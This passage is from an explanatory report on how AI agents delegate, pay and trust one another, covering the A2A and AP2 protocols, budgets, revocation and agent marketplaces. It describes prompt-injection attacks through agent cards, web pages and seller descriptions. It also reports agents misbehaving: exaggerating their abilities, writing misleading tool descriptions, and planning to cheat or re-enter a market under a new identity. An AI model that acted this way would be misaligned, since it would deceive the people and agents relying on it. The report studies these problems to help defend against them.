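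Open-ended tasks are also harder to hand over. The positions of 20 disks fit on a few lines and are all the next agent needs. In research, an agent has to decide which findings to pass on. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates that each extra layer of agents loses about 46% of the findings. Most of this estimate comes from searches that returned one result, which the agent mentioned in its next turn only 57% of the time. The estimate is probably too high, because it counts a result as lost even if the agent rightly ignored it as useless. Even so, splitting research into thousands of tiny steps would probably discard much of what the agents found, and voting can't recover a fact that no agent passed on.

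### Voting before acting

MAKER has no rollback, so its only protection is to keep wrong moves from winning votes. If one had won, the next agents would have accepted the resulting position and continued from there, with no earlier position to compare it with. Nothing outside the program was at risk, since the moves were only text and the researchers could have restarted the puzzle at any point.

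A travel company could use the same kind of vote before it books a flight. Three agents could each draft the request, and an ordinary program could send it to the airline only once enough drafts agreed. If each agent voted by making a booking instead, the company would buy three tickets. Drafting also requires no access to the airline's system, so only the program that sends the request would need a credential.

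## Proving who an agent acts for and what it may do

A travel company that owns all the agents can decide which program holds the credential for booking flights. It's harder when the agents belong to different companies. A hotel that gets a booking request from an unfamiliar agent needs to know whose agent it is, whether that person agreed to the purchase, and how they will pay. Two open protocols cover parts of this problem. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and exchange work, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a person's consent to a purchase.

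Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent to book a flight and a hotel in Lisbon for 21 to 23 June and spend at most $500. The travel agent delegates the bookings to a hotel agent and a flight agent, each run by another company.

### Finding another agent

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data.

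An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a structured file at a standard address on its website. The required fields include the agent's name, its skills and the addresses where it accepts messages, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. The travel agent reads the hotel agent's card, checks whether the listed skills fit, and sends a message asking for a room in Lisbon. The hotel agent can respond by creating a task, which has an ID and a state such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". The travel agent uses the ID to track or cancel the task.

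The card can also list the login methods the hotel agent accepts. A common one is OAuth, the web standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that A2A standardises logins and broad permissions, but not permission for a specific operation such as booking one room.

The travel agent has to read the card before it has any reason to trust it. An attacker could copy a genuine card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the description that mislead the model reading it, as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*. A2A therefore lets an agent's operator sign the card. The operator's software puts the card into a standard form, with fixed spacing and field order, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private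 key. The travel agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the address.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key approved the card, and a fraudster can sign a fraudulent card with their own key. The travel agent still has to decide whether the key belongs to a company it wants to deal with. A2A has no standard registry to help, so companies have to build or buy their own directories. Signing and checking are also optional, according to *Card Signing* in the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents.

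Sometimes an agent discovers partway through a task that it needs more permission. In A2A, the hotel agent can change the task's state to "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. If the travel agent can't approve the request, it can put its own task into the same state, which passes the request up to the user. The change of state does not itself grant permission, and a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages. Ghumare advises sending any credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent in a chain can read any credential passed along it.

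### Signed consent for a purchase

A2A leaves payment to other protocols. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. In April 2026 it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the donation is meant to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. One FIDO working group covers how users delegate actions to agents. Another is developing payment specifications from AP2 and a Mastercard framework called Verifiable Intent, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. AP2 was still at version 0.2 in late August 2026.

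AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a hotel review. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to carry out all the checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

The protocol's main tool is the mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Mandates can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has yet to choose, while a closed mandate approves a specific purchase.

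If the user is present, they can review the finished booking and sign the closed mandates themselves. Otherwise they sign open mandates in advance and the agent closes them later. The user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code, such as one in a phone's wallet app. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires each open mandate to contain the public key of the agent that may use it, so a thief who copies the mandate can't close it without that agent's private key.

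It is easiest to start with the travel agent booking a hotel itself while the user is away. The agent drafts open mandates with a $500 limit and a list of acceptable hotels, and the user signs them. A hotel then offers a room for $280 and signs the offer. The agent closes both mandates for that offer and shows the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which releases a payment credential. The agent passes this credential to the hotel together with the checkout mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the signing and checking as follows:

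| Party | What it signs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| User, on the trusted surface | Open mandates | That the limits shown are the ones they want |
| Hotel | Its offer and a checkout receipt | That the checkout mandate matches its offer and the user's limits |
| Travel agent | Closed mandates | That the purchase fits the open mandates |
| Credential provider | An error receipt if it refuses | That the payment mandate meets the user's limits |
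| Hotel's payment processor | A payment receipt | That the payment credential is for this purchase |

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the hotel's signed offer. A hash is a short string computed from data, and any change to the data gives a different hash. If the hotel raises the price to $320 after the agent closes the mandates, the hashes will no longer match. The hashes also prevent a thief from attaching the payment mandate to a different purchase. AP2 is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping. In UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), the checkout mandate includes the merchant's whole signed offer, so the buyer's signature covers the merchant's signature too.

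These checks enforce only the limits that somebody wrote down. If the agent drafts an open mandate for 14 June and the user signs it without noticing, the hotel will correctly accept a booking for the wrong week. The standard payment limits cover the amount, payee, payment method and payment date, but not the dates of a stay. Companies can define new limits, such as one for travel dates. But anyone checking a mandate must reject limits they don't recognise, so a hotel would turn these bookings away until its software supported the new limit. Rejecting them is inconvenient, but much safer than ignoring the limit.

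Software can also misread the units of a spending limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as an example. If one company's software writes the limit in cents and another's reads it as dollars, a $500 limit becomes $50,000.

### Dividing $500 between two agents

Version 0.2 of AP2 does not specify how one shopping agent can delegate a mandate to another. The travel agent could avoid the problem by remaining the only buyer. The hotel and flight agents would then return offers for the travel agent to check and sign, and neither would need permission to spend. Alternatively, the user could sign separate mandates for the hotel and flight agents.

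A more flexible system would let the travel agent pass on part of its own permission. Each delegation should then narrow what the next agent may do:

| Who grants permission | Spending limit | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to travel agent | $500 in total | A flight and a hotel for the Lisbon trip | After a day |
| Travel agent to hotel agent | $300 | A hotel in Lisbon, 21 to 23 June | After an hour |
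| Hotel agent's final approval | $280 | One room in one signed offer | After one use |

If *P* is the set of purchases the user allowed and *C*1, *C*2 and so on are the restrictions that agents add, the last agent may make only the purchases in

*P* ∩ *C*1 ∩ *C*2 ∩ …

This set can shrink at each step but never grow. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, enforce this without requiring agents to behave well. The issuer has a secret key *K* and gives the travel agent a permission *m* with the tag

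*t*0 = *H*(*K*, *m*)

where *H* is a keyed hash. To add a restriction *c*1, the travel agent computes

*t*1 = *H*(*t*0, *c*1)

and gives the hotel agent *m*, *c*1 and *t*1, but not *t*0. The hotel agent can add further restrictions in the same way. It can't remove *c*1, because it would need *t*0, and working backwards from *t*1 is practically impossible. The issuer knows *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and check the result.

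Narrowing each permission does not keep the total within the original limit, though. If the travel agent allows each of the other two agents to spend $300, each permission is narrower than the travel agent's own, but together they allow $600.

A running total enforces a budget only if the system updates it correctly when payments overlap. AP2 has a budget limit for mandates that an agent may use more than once. Whoever checks a payment adds it to the amount already spent, approves it if the sum is within the budget, and then records the new total. If the hotel and flight agents each request $300 at almost the same moment, both checks may read a total of $0 and approve the payment, so the agents spend $600 from a $500 budget. Databases have to prevent the same kind of interference between simultaneous transactions.

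The solution is to reserve the money atomically, which means checking the balance and reducing it in a single step that no other request can interrupt. If *r* is the amount remaining and *a* is the amount requested, the system does the following:

if *r* ≥ *a*, replace *r* with *r* − *a*; otherwise refuse

The hotel agent's request reduces *r* from $500 to $200. The flight agent's request then fails, and that agent can look for a cheaper flight or ask the user for more money. *r* never falls below zero, no matter how many agents make requests at once. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system also tracks budgets, and its guarantee likewise assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

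*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the ChainIT Authority Protocol, which uses this kind of reservation. The protocol reserves the money first and then issues a single-use credential for one exact transaction. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues work for ChainIT and are describing their own company's design.

The system also has to release any unspent part of a reservation once the outcome is known. If the room costs $280, the system should return the other $20 to the budget, and if the booking fails, it should return all $300. If the hotel never replies, the money has to stay reserved until somebody finds out whether the payment went through. Releasing it too early could let the flight agent spend money that the hotel has already taken.

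This requires one shared record of the budget. If the hotel and flight agents pay through different credential providers that don't share a total, each provider will approve a $300 payment as within the $500 budget, even though the two payments total $600. A fixed split, such as $300 for the hotel and $200 for the flight, needs no shared record. But if the hotel costs only $180, the flight agent can't use the $120 left over. Reserving money from a shared budget is probably better for a single trip, while a fixed split may be more practical for thousands of agents across many companies.

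### When the model decides what it may do

Narrow permissions are useful only if the software running the agents enforces them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) argues that common frameworks for building agents leave enforcement to the language model. Typically, a developer gives the main agent a broad credential, which it passes unchanged to other agents and tools, and the model then decides whether an action is allowed. An attacker who takes control of the model through prompt injection also controls that decision. The paper therefore assumes that the attacker can write everything the model outputs, and examines what the agent could still do.

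One danger is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and misuses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, someone with no authority to spend the user's money might write a web page that tricks the hotel agent into paying it to a fraudulent company. Checking the agent's identity doesn't prevent this, because the payment request does come from the hotel agent.

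Dantuluri and Sundi consider three other threats. An attacker could steal a credential and use it elsewhere, cause an agent to seek or use permissions its task doesn't require, or take over a sub-agent whose permissions are too broad.

They derive eight requirements from these threats. Every permission should trace back to a person's grant and narrow with each delegation. Credentials should work only for the program that received them and expire quickly, and keys should change regularly. Revocation should take effect promptly, and a tamper-evident log should record every important action. Something other than the model should decide what is allowed.

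They then assessed three frameworks and MCP's rules for authorisation:

| System | Method | Threats prevented by default | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent | None of 4 | None of 8 |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | None of 4 | None of 8 |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code | None of 4 | None of 8 |
| MCP authorisation | Read the specification | 1 partly | 1 fully, 5 partly |

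Of the three frameworks, only LangGraph was run, using a scripted agent instead of a language model. This is reasonable because the question is whether the framework stops a forbidden tool call, not how often a model attempts one. The results apply only to default settings. Developers can add their own checks, and none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

The MCP score is less certain because another table in the same paper reverses three of the ratings above. In that table, MCP gets no credit for changing keys or for revocation, and partial credit for keeping an audit log.

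Dantuluri and Sundi cite two other studies that support the main finding. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents. By default, none of them rechecked a model's tool call using its actual details, such as the amount of a payment, before carrying it out. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covered 7,973 live servers. Over 40% offered tools without any login, and all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw. Many systems in use therefore lack even the protections that existing standards provide.

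Dantuluri and Sundi's own solution is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each delegation, it issues a new, short-lived token that grants narrower permissions and works only for the receiving program. It then checks every tool call without consulting a model. In their tests, the broker stopped all four threats and 11 attacks on its design, and it rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model needs to respond.

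Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 with a shared broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. This shows that the broker enforces limits, but the average only reflects how small the delegated tasks were, so it doesn't show that real tasks need so few permissions. Rejecting random tokens is also an easy test for any sound signature scheme. They have not yet connected the broker to the frameworks, tested it with a live model, or released its code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

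The claim to block confused deputies holds only for actions outside an agent's permission. The broker can stop the hotel agent from paying an unapproved company, for example. But if the agent may book any hotel in Lisbon for up to $300, a malicious web page could still steer it to a terrible one for $299, and the broker would approve the booking. AP2 has the same limitation, and uses mandates to cap the possible loss rather than to guarantee a good choice. This is a strong reason to keep permissions narrow even when every agent seems reliable.

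### Withdrawing permission and keeping records

If the user cancels the trip while the agents are still working, revoking the travel agent's permission should also revoke the permissions it gave to the hotel and flight agents. One way to do this is to list in each new token the IDs of all earlier tokens in the delegation chain. A hotel can then reject a token if any token on its list has been revoked.

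Revoking a token works only if the hotel has an up-to-date list of revoked tokens. If tokens last ten minutes and the hotel doesn't check for revocations, an agent whose token has been revoked can keep booking for up to ten minutes. Asking the issuer before every purchase prevents this, but then nobody can buy anything while the issuer's system is down. Short lifetimes are a reasonable compromise for small purchases, and asking the issuer makes more sense for large ones.

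Several designs combine revocation with expiry. Under the proposed *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, a delegated credential can't stay valid longer than the one it came from. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample payment mandate in its documentation lasts one hour.

Revocation is more complicated when agents serve several people. If two customers have authorised the same hotel agent, one customer's cancellation should not stop the other's booking. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that treats delegations as links in a graph. Revoking a permission removes one link, and an agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain of valid permissions leads to it. They also warn that an agent may keep working after the agent that delegated the task has changed plans, and that a queued action may still be waiting when its approval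 ends. The system therefore needs to check permission again just before the action takes effect. If a payment has already gone through, it has to be refunded instead.

A single-use permission limits the damage from a stolen or repeated request. A closed AP2 mandate is valid for only one purchase, but an agent could try to close the same open mandate twice to book two different hotels. AP2 forbids the agent from trying again until it receives a signed rejection of its first attempt. Credential providers and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

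The rule therefore depends heavily on the shopping agent's own software. AP2's documentation assigns the rule to the "non-deterministic portion" of that software, which would be the language model that the documentation elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. This is probably a drafting error, since another passage suggests that ordinary code should check each mandate before signing it. The ChainIT design is stricter because the payment system uses up the credential in the same step that commits the payment, so a second attempt fails whatever the agent does.

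Signed records also help people work out what went wrong. Each AP2 receipt contains the hash of the mandate it corresponds to, so an investigator can match each receipt to its mandate. If the user arrives in Lisbon to find a booking for the wrong week, these records may show whether the user approved the wrong dates, the agent chose them, or the hotel did not honor its offer. AP2 leaves it to others to decide who should bear the loss and how long to keep the records.

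Some proposals add a log in which every entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. The *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (2026) combines such a log with spending limits and revocation along the whole chain of delegations. Someone who controls the entire log could still rewrite it from the altered entry onwards, so another party should regularly save the latest hash. The log also can't show whether an agent's reports are true.

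### Existing web standards or a new trust layer

Researchers disagree about whether existing standards can support all this. OAuth can already express limited permissions, and its 2020 Token Exchange extension can record that one service is acting on behalf of another. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity and renews it automatically. Dantuluri and Sundi found that none of the nine standards they examined met all eight requirements. They consider the individual parts mature but say there is no standard way to combine them for delegation between agents.

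Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *InterSAGE* for new trust layers that would work alongside A2A and MCP. They object that OAuth is designed for a person authorising an app, but two agents may need to authenticate each other without a person present. The certificates behind secure websites identify a domain, but not who built an agent or what code it runs, and SPIFFE identifies a running program but not its developer.

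InterSAGE has four layers: identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability. Each agent's identity card has separately verifiable signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs, so someone who takes over the operator's systems can't pass the agent off as another developer's work. Skills and tools also come with credentials signed by their suppliers, unlike the self-written descriptions on an A2A card. The developer caps the agent's permissions, and later stages can only lower that cap. The same group's earlier design, BlockA2A, relied on a blockchain, but they dropped that requirement because of the delays, the fees and the need for everyone to share one ledger.

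The richer identity would help a hotel deal with an unfamiliar agent, but the hotel would still have to decide which developers and operators to trust. A signature on an agent's code is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave, because the same code can act very differently when its model reads a malicious web page. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that each part of InterSAGE has precedents and present the combination as the new contribution. They set out a design and leave performance tests and detailed proofs to later work.

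For the Lisbon trip, extending existing standards seems the better choice at present. The most urgent needs are narrow permissions, a shared budget and checks outside the model, and none of these requires a new form of identity. AP2 is a compromise that defines new mandates but builds them from existing formats for signed data. The case for something like InterSAGE is stronger where companies share no identity provider or need to know exactly which code an agent is running.

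Standards bodies have not settled the matter. NIST was still asking for views in its February 2026 draft. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, individuals have submitted several competing drafts:

- The *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026) adds information about the agent, its task and the chain of delegation to OAuth tokens. Its February version expired on 6 August.
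- The *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* avoids central identity providers and uses decentralised identifiers, which an agent can hold without an account at any one company.
- Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)*, proposes a companion to A2A and MCP that covers permissions, delegation and revocation.
- The *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), submitted in September, packages an agent's task, its limits and its period of validity into one signed record.

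Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version lasts at most six months, so these are proposals, not IETF standards. Two of them share the abbreviation AAP.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AP2 with other payment protocols for agents in early 2026 and judged the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, the most mature in practice. It described AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation. The website analysis company Lumar (2026) reported that AP2 had reached early pilots by late July, but found no verified use in production by third parties.

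## Judging whether another agent's claims are true

A mandate can show that a hotel agent is allowed to spend $300, but not whether it is good at finding hotels. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes how an orchestrator using A2A has to judge the agent's ability mostly from what its operator wrote on the agent card. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that the card has no field for how often the agent succeeds. A reliable agent and a poor one can therefore publish the same card.

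### When the highest claim wins

Adding a quality score to the card could make matters worse. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, examined an orchestrator that gives each task to the agent with the highest score. If agents report their own scores, this can produce worse results than choosing at random, which Prakash calls the provenance paradox. These invented scores for four hotel agents show how it happens:

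| Hotel agent (invented) | True quality | Claimed quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.95 |

D, the worst agent, makes the highest claim. Choosing at random would give an average quality of 0.725, and choosing by true quality would give 0.90. One dishonest agent is enough to get the worst agent chosen, because only the top claim matters. But if D's true quality were 0.85, choosing it would still be better than choosing at random. The paradox appears only when the top claimant is worse than average. Large exaggerations make that likely, because scores stop at 1 and only a poor agent has room to exaggerate by much.

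Prakash simulated ten agents with true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three added 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. The simulation used no language models. The quality of each result was the agent's true quality plus a little random variation. Each rule assigned 100 tasks:

| Routing rule | Average quality | Tasks given to exaggerating agents |
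|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 | 0% |

An attested score is one that someone else has verified. In the simulation, the attested rule used the true qualities, so the 0.95 is what perfect attestation would achieve and doesn't measure how well real attestations work.

The paradox was also less common than the main result suggests. Prakash varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and the size of the exaggerations. Choosing by self-reported scores did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations, mostly where at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount.

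A test with real models gave weaker results. The three agents were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku that had to answer in one or two sentences but claimed the highest quality. Over ten reasoning tasks, choosing by self-reported score always picked the restricted Haiku, whose answers averaged 8.90 out of 10. Choosing by attested score always picked Sonnet, whose answers averaged 9.30, the same as choosing at random. Sonnet was also the judge, so it graded its own answers.

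Agents can overstate their abilities without meaning to. In *EAIR* (2026), an orchestrator had to pick one of three agents to review a software contract, using only the agents' own estimates of how well they would do. The agent that overestimated itself most, by 0.148 on average, had no incentive to exaggerate, while the agent that did have an incentive gave an almost exact estimate. Screening out dishonest operators would therefore not prevent all overestimates.

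### Contracts and attestations

Prakash proposes adding a delegation contract to each task that states the objective, success criteria, deadline, budget and how many times agents may pass the task on. For example, an orchestrator might ask for a summary of at most 300 words and allow 6,000 tokens. If the worker uses 8,200, the orchestrator's software reports a violation but keeps the summary, so the orchestrator can still accept it or try a cheaper agent. Under a more lenient contract, the software would accept the result and log the violation.

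The contract can't make the worker comply. The orchestrator checks compliance only after the work is done, the worker may misreport its token use, and the success criteria are ordinary text that software can't reliably test. A contract could catch a hotel booking for the wrong week, but only if it included the dates and something compared them with the reservation.

Prakash's second proposal is to label every quality score with its source. The source can be the agent's own claim, earlier work observed by the orchestrator's system, an attestation from a named third party, or an outside benchmark. An orchestrator can then ignore scores that agents claimed for themselves. Prakash has not yet specified how third parties would sign their attestations or when these would expire. Without signatures, a dishonest agent could attach a false label.

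A sound attestation establishes who ran which test on which version of an agent, and what the agent scored. Mittal gives the example of an attestation that an agent summarises a type of legal clause with about 91% reliability on a named benchmark. It also includes the test's date and size, the model version, and a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, and it expires after 30 days. If the test is public, anyone can rerun it and catch an attester who invented the result.

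Attestations still leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 test cases, a score of 91% is compatible with a true rate of about 85% to 97%. The operator may replace the model the next day without changing the card. An attester who favours an agent can choose tests that suit it, and rerunning those tests won't reveal the bias. An average also can't show whether a particular summary is wrong. Sharing attestations saves each company from running its own tests, but one attester's mistake can then mislead all of them. Mittal therefore recommends that companies compare attestations with their own results.

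### Agents that buy from other agents

Prakash's orchestrator followed a fixed rule, whereas a real one reads claims and offers and decides for itself. Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this in *Magentic Marketplace*, using a simulated market. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models.

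Most agents took the first offer they received. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the same study, gives these shares:

| Customer's agent | Took first offer | Took second | Took third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

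GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but it still took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first typically made a business 10 to 30 times more likely to be chosen than responding last. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 purchases per model. The differences between models may therefore be due to chance, but the bias they share is too strong to be explained that way.

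A business in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its offer. The order of the search results had little effect on the stronger models, so the problem seems to be that agents don't wait for other offers. An ordinary program could largely prevent this by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them to the agent together.

The researchers also had businesses make misleading claims, such as fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and had some use prompt injection. None of this had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, although the strongest prompt injection influenced Gemini's choice of restaurants. With GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection could redirect every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews were enough to win extra payments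 from the two smaller models.

### What newer tests show

Those models are now well behind the best available, but newer models may still have the same problems. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, still checks each model for first-offer bias before measuring its other preferences. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), all 18 models negotiated better prices than a supplier's opening quote. That is encouraging, but negotiating with one supplier doesn't show that a model would wait for offers from others.

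Misleading claims still work on many models. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models as product recommenders. Appeals to authority succeeded 73% of the time and claims of popularity 51%. An appeal to authority helped a product about as much as a 15% price cut.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used real products, ten tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram, and first ran each one to find out which questions it could answer. Seller agents then rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds. Each seller saw a real sample of its tool's output and was told only to get the tool chosen more often. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

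With the vendors' original descriptions, 89% of buyers' choices on Amazon were tools that could answer the question. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, this fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%. About half of the data these sellers promised was missing from the samples they had seen. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions, until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly took whichever came first in the list.

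Sellers running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also exaggerated, but much less than the Gemini sellers, and the buyers' success rate never fell by more than seven points. Telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned made their exaggeration mild too. But a buyer can't control a seller's instructions, and even a more capable buyer can't spot a false description if it has nothing to compare it with.

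The claims in this market became nearly useless, whereas those in Prakash's simulation were worse than useless. This is probably because every seller in this market exaggerated, so a bold claim revealed very little. In Prakash's simulation, only poor agents exaggerated, so the boldest claim was a sign of poor quality.

Mittal compares this situation to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they pay only an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, an operator has little reason to pay for a more reliable agent if a cheap one can make the same claims. Mittal argues that honesty becomes worthwhile only when keeping up a false claim costs more than it earns. Reputation, checks on the work and financial stakes can raise that cost.

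### Reputation from past work

Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces should show what each tool has returned in the past next to its description. These records are harder to fake than a description and easy to collect, because the marketplace can already observe the tools running. They are less useful for new agents, which have no record, and for agents whose operators have recently changed the model.

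The greatest weakness of reputation systems is that an agent with a bad record can often return under a new name. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market where GPT-4o agents sold products to one another's customers and buyers rated them. When asked about their plans, 63% of sellers considered re-entering under a new identity. All of them planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. The questions may have suggested some of these ideas, but both strategies would work. A marketplace can limit the damage by giving newcomers only small jobs, although this also holds back honest newcomers and protects established agents from competition.

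Ratings also depend on customers noticing bad work. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, the company randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so customer ratings would not have revealed which agent was better.

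### Checking the work itself

Checking a claim directly avoids relying on the agent's past performance, and is worth doing if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. For example, if a hotel agent gets 5% of bookings wrong and each mistake costs $300, a check that catches every mistake saves an average of $15 per booking. Looking up a reservation and comparing the dates costs far less.

Other work takes much more effort to check. To verify a summary of a legal contract, somebody has to read the contract, which is most of the delegated work. Mittal suggests first giving the agent a test task with a known answer. This takes less effort, but it shows only that the agent can do the test task, and good tests are themselves laborious to design.

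A separate agent can also check the work. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, from the company Virtuals, a neutral account holds the payment until an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker could compromise the evaluator. The evaluator could also make honest mistakes, as did the reviewers who adopted wrong answers from a colleague's draft. Even so, withholding payment gives customers recourse that many now lack. The proposal for a related standard, ERC-8183, cites over $3 million in trades between agents without this kind of protection, although nobody has audited that figure.

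### Stakes and penalties

A seller can also back a claim with money that it loses if the claim is false. Lei and colleagues added this option to their market. A seller earned $4 from an honest sale of a good product and $6 from passing off a poor one as good. If it had staked $8 on the claim and a buyer successfully challenged it, the $6 profit became a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share *q* of such sales, the average profit from cheating is

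6 − 8*q*

which is less than the honest $4 once *q* exceeds one quarter. A stake therefore works only if buyers check often enough. In this market they had every reason to, because they learned a product's true quality after buying it and a challenge cost only $1.

Averaged over five runs of each version, false sales fell from 45.8 with ratings alone to 14.0 with ratings and stakes. Sellers' total profits also rose, because buyers bought more. But the benefit depends heavily on the setting. In later tests, where sellers could message one another and faced financial pressure, there were only 7 to 10 false sales with ratings alone. Stakes reduced these to between zero and one under two kinds of pressure, but made little difference in a price war (8.0 compared with 9.8).

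*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses another way to penalise overconfidence. Agents bid for each task, and the highest bidder pays its bid and earns a reward based on the quality of its answer. An agent that overestimates itself therefore tends to lose money. Agents may bid less than a task is worth to them, so the best one doesn't always win, which can waste up to about 37% of the possible value. Like a stake, the auction requires somebody to judge the quality of the work.

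A stake deters cheating only if it is larger than the possible gain, and it fully compensates the customer only if it is larger than the loss. Both conditions can easily fail. Suppose a hotel agent stakes $100 and accepts 50 bookings of $300 at once. Its operator could disappear with $15,000. Or an honest mistake could cause one customer to miss a $5,000 event, and the stake would cover only 2% of the loss. Requiring much larger stakes would solve this but exclude small operators who can't afford them.

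For the Lisbon trip, checking the reservation is the best of the three methods. It takes little effort, works with an agent that has no history, and catches honest mistakes as well as fraud. The travel agent can still correct a wrong date if it checks before the hotel's cancellation deadline. Reputation and stakes are more useful for work like the legal summary, where the customer may not discover a mistake until long after paying.

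## A deleted production database and the limits of backups

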